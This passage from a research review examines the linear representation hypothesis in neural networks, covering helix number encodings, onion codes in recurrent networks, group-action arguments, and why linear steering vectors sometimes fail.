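where $C$ is a matrix and the periods $T_i$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period, this is a spiral around a straight axis (a helix). The fit worked in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

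To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right number. In the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they substituted the true activation. Using an equal number of principal components raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial in $a$ with as many terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. On three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the principal components worked better than the helix, so the activations probably contain structure that the helix doesn't capture.

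A linear probe can recover the number $a$ from a perfect helix because $a$ is one of the fitted functions, even though the encoder isn't linear in $a$. The same is true of the parabola $(z, z^2)$. Reverse $R^2$ would reveal the nonlinearity. The helix is linear in a longer list of variables that describe the number's size and its remainders. Predicting digits requires those remainders, since the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers being added.

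Lee and colleagues observe that most reported nonlinear encodings come from the last layer, which would be a problem for a theory that covers only that layer. They include the helix among these encodings. But Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to the first number's activation, starting from the earliest layers, while the model's answer comes from the last token of the prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the activations they fitted.

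### Choosing between shapes

Researchers usually find a circle or a spiral by looking for one. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, let several shapes compete. For each candidate, such as a line, a circle or a set of equally spaced clusters, they compute the distances $d(y_i, y_j)$ that the labelled values should have. They then look for a linear map $W$ from activations to three dimensions that minimises

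$$\sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert W(x_i - x_j)\rVert^2 - d(y_i, y_j)^2\right)^2,$$

and score each shape on examples they held out.

They applied this to dates, times of day, durations and other expressions of time in small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The best shape differed between variables but was largely the same across models. Within the same context, changing the question, for instance from who acted first to who was born in spring, could also change the best shape. This makes sense in terms of log-odds, because the next word depends on a different function of the date for each question. Adding noise to the directions that carried the shape made the models' answers consistently worse, while the same noise in random directions had little effect.

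As with a linear probe, the activations may vary in many ways that the map does not capture. Different shapes also often had similar scores, so Tiblias and colleagues needed statistical tests to choose between them.

### Onion codes

The result hardest to reconcile with the strong form of the hypothesis comes from a much simpler network. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. The network has to store the whole sequence in one vector before it starts repeating it.

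They found that the smallest networks stored a token's position by its magnitude. Roughly, if $e_i$ is the direction for symbol $i$, the stored vector is

$$h = s_1 e_{i_1} + s_2 e_{i_2} + s_3 e_{i_3} + \dots,$$

with scales $s_j$ that shrink quickly. The first token dominates, so the network can output it. It then feeds that token back in and subtracts its contribution, which leaves the second token as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

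No fixed direction can read the second token. Suppose $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0.1$, and each symbol has its own coordinate. After two tokens, the coordinate for "c" is 0 if "c" is absent, 0.1 if it is only the second token, 1 if it is only the first, and 1.1 if it is both. The second token is "c" at 0.1 and 1.1 but not at 0 and 1, so no threshold separates the two cases, and including the other coordinates doesn't help.

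The researchers tested this account by trying to change one stored token and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. The table shows how often this worked for networks of different sizes. The first two methods look for a separate linear subspace for each position or each pair of neighbouring tokens. The third adds the difference between two learned token vectors, scaled for the position.

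| Method | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the 64-unit networks, linear probes and ordinary nonlinear probes both failed to decode the sequence, but an "onion" probe, which peels off the tokens one by one, decoded it almost perfectly. The large networks do have linear subspaces. The onion probe works on them too, probably because their gates also close in order as the sequence goes on.

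The onion code is close to a linear encoding if the latent variables are 270 yes-or-no indicators, one for each combination of symbol and position. The formula for $h$ is a weighted sum of these indicators, so replacing a token adds the same vector whatever the other tokens are. The success of the third method suggests that this is roughly true of the trained networks. But linear decoding fails, as it does when a network stores sparse latents in too few dimensions. The null space argument for recovering sparse latents doesn't apply here, because the columns for one symbol at different positions are nearly parallel. The network can still recover the sequence because each indicator is either 0 or 1.

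Lack of space is part of the explanation, since only small networks relied on the onion code. But it can't be the whole explanation, because equally small networks learned linear subspaces when Csordás and colleagues trained them without feeding their outputs back in. The feedback makes peeling possible. The theorem doesn't cover this arrangement, because the head has to read only the next token from $h$, and further nonlinear steps recover the rest.

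A counterexample to the theorem would be a network close to its minimum loss, with enough dimensions and log-odds linear in the latents, whose last layer encodes the label-relevant latents along a curve. None of the circles, spirals or onions meets all these conditions. The onion does refute the strong linear representation hypothesis, if a linear feature must be readable along a fixed direction.

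### Can anyone refute the hypothesis?

Lee and colleagues argue that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" isn't a well-defined question. They would replace it with claims that fix the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. A feature $y(x)$ is then linearly represented if some $W$ and $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\ell\big(W f(x) + b,\ y(x)\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation at the chosen layer, and the researcher sets the loss $\ell$ and the tolerance $\varepsilon$. A separate claim, that the model uses the feature, requires an intervention that changes the output in the expected way.

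Fixing the feature in advance stops a defender from redefining it after a failure. Switching from "black" to "mine" in Othello would then count as testing a second hypothesis. But the test is easy to pass, as wide untrained networks and the tetrahedron show. If the mean activations for the seven weekdays pointed in independent directions, a probe could read the numbers 0 to 6 from the weekdays without revealing the circle. Reverse $R^2$ or a parallelism score would make the test stricter. Adopting the proposal also means giving up on a general law, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet explain why the claim holds for some combinations of model, layer, feature and dataset and not others.

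Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis must also state which changes to a representation only change how it is described. They specify these changes with a group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. Different groups give different hypotheses, so they regard the linear representation hypothesis as a family of claims.

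Their main example is the difference between a probe and a steering vector, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. Both are lists of numbers of the same length. But if we replace every activation $h$ by $Ah$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, while a probe $w$ has to become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same readings. For example, if $v = w = (1, 1)$ and $A$ stretches the first coordinate tenfold, the steering vector becomes $(10, 1)$ and the probe becomes $(0.1, 1)$. Their cosine similarity falls from 1 to about 0.2, although both still do what they did before.

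The identifiability theorem allows any invertible linear change, so it doesn't determine angles or lengths. Such a change doesn't affect the result of Lee and colleagues' test, because $W$ can absorb it.

One objection is that training produces one network, so its angles are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that a researcher who wants to generalise must show that the angles are stable across training runs.

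Defenders of the hypothesis can also stop claiming that it holds universally. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list most of the cases above as counterexamples and cite the success of probes, steering and sparse autoencoders as evidence in favour. They conclude that the hypothesis is best seen as "a useful approximation that holds in some settings". This position is reasonable for someone choosing tools, but as a scientific claim it needs an estimate of the approximation's error, which varies widely. Editing by linear subspaces succeeded every time in the largest recurrent networks and never in the smallest.

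### When linear steering fails

Steering puts the approximation to a practical test. Adding one fixed vector should work if the variable has the same direction in every context.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied why steering vectors work for some behaviours and not others, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each set, the steering vector was the average difference between activations for answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and also when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector.

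Agreement between individual differences is close to what the parallelism score measures, so the first finding fits the idea that steering needs a fixed direction. Braun attributes the failures to nonlinear representations. That is plausible, but the differences would also disagree if the examples were noisy or the model barely represented the behaviour. Braun also found that seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors with clearly different directions but similar effects. We would expect this if the vectors differ mainly in components that don't affect the later layers.

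Linear steering sometimes fails for clearly geometric reasons. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B between answers to questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. Moving in a straight line between two answers' average activations often made probability jump between values that aren't neighbours. Following a smooth curve fitted through all the averages moved probability through the values in order. Distances along the curve also matched distances between the model's output distributions better than straight-line distances did. For ages, the correlation was 0.999 for distances along the curve and 0.36 for straight-line distances.

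The log-odds equation helps to explain the jumps. If we steer the vector that the linear head reads, a straight path from $h_0$ to $h_1$ changes every score at a constant rate, so a fraction $t$ of the way along,

$$p_t(y) \propto p_0(y)^{1-t}\, p_1(y)^t.$$

Suppose we steer from age 5 to age 9. If the log-probability of each age falls with the square of its distance from the answer, the most likely age halfway along is 7, and the answer changes smoothly. But if every wrong age has a log-probability 6 below the right one, then halfway along 5 and 9 are each 3 below their peak and 7 is still 6 below, so the answer jumps from 5 to 9. The log-odds are linear in age only in the first case. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of 32, so the formula is only approximate for their experiment.

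Steering along the curve also has limits. Gupta and colleagues found that the weekday answer changed smoothly only when they steered near the output. When they steered at layer 2 along a curve fitted in the same way, the answer stayed almost constant near each day and changed abruptly between days.
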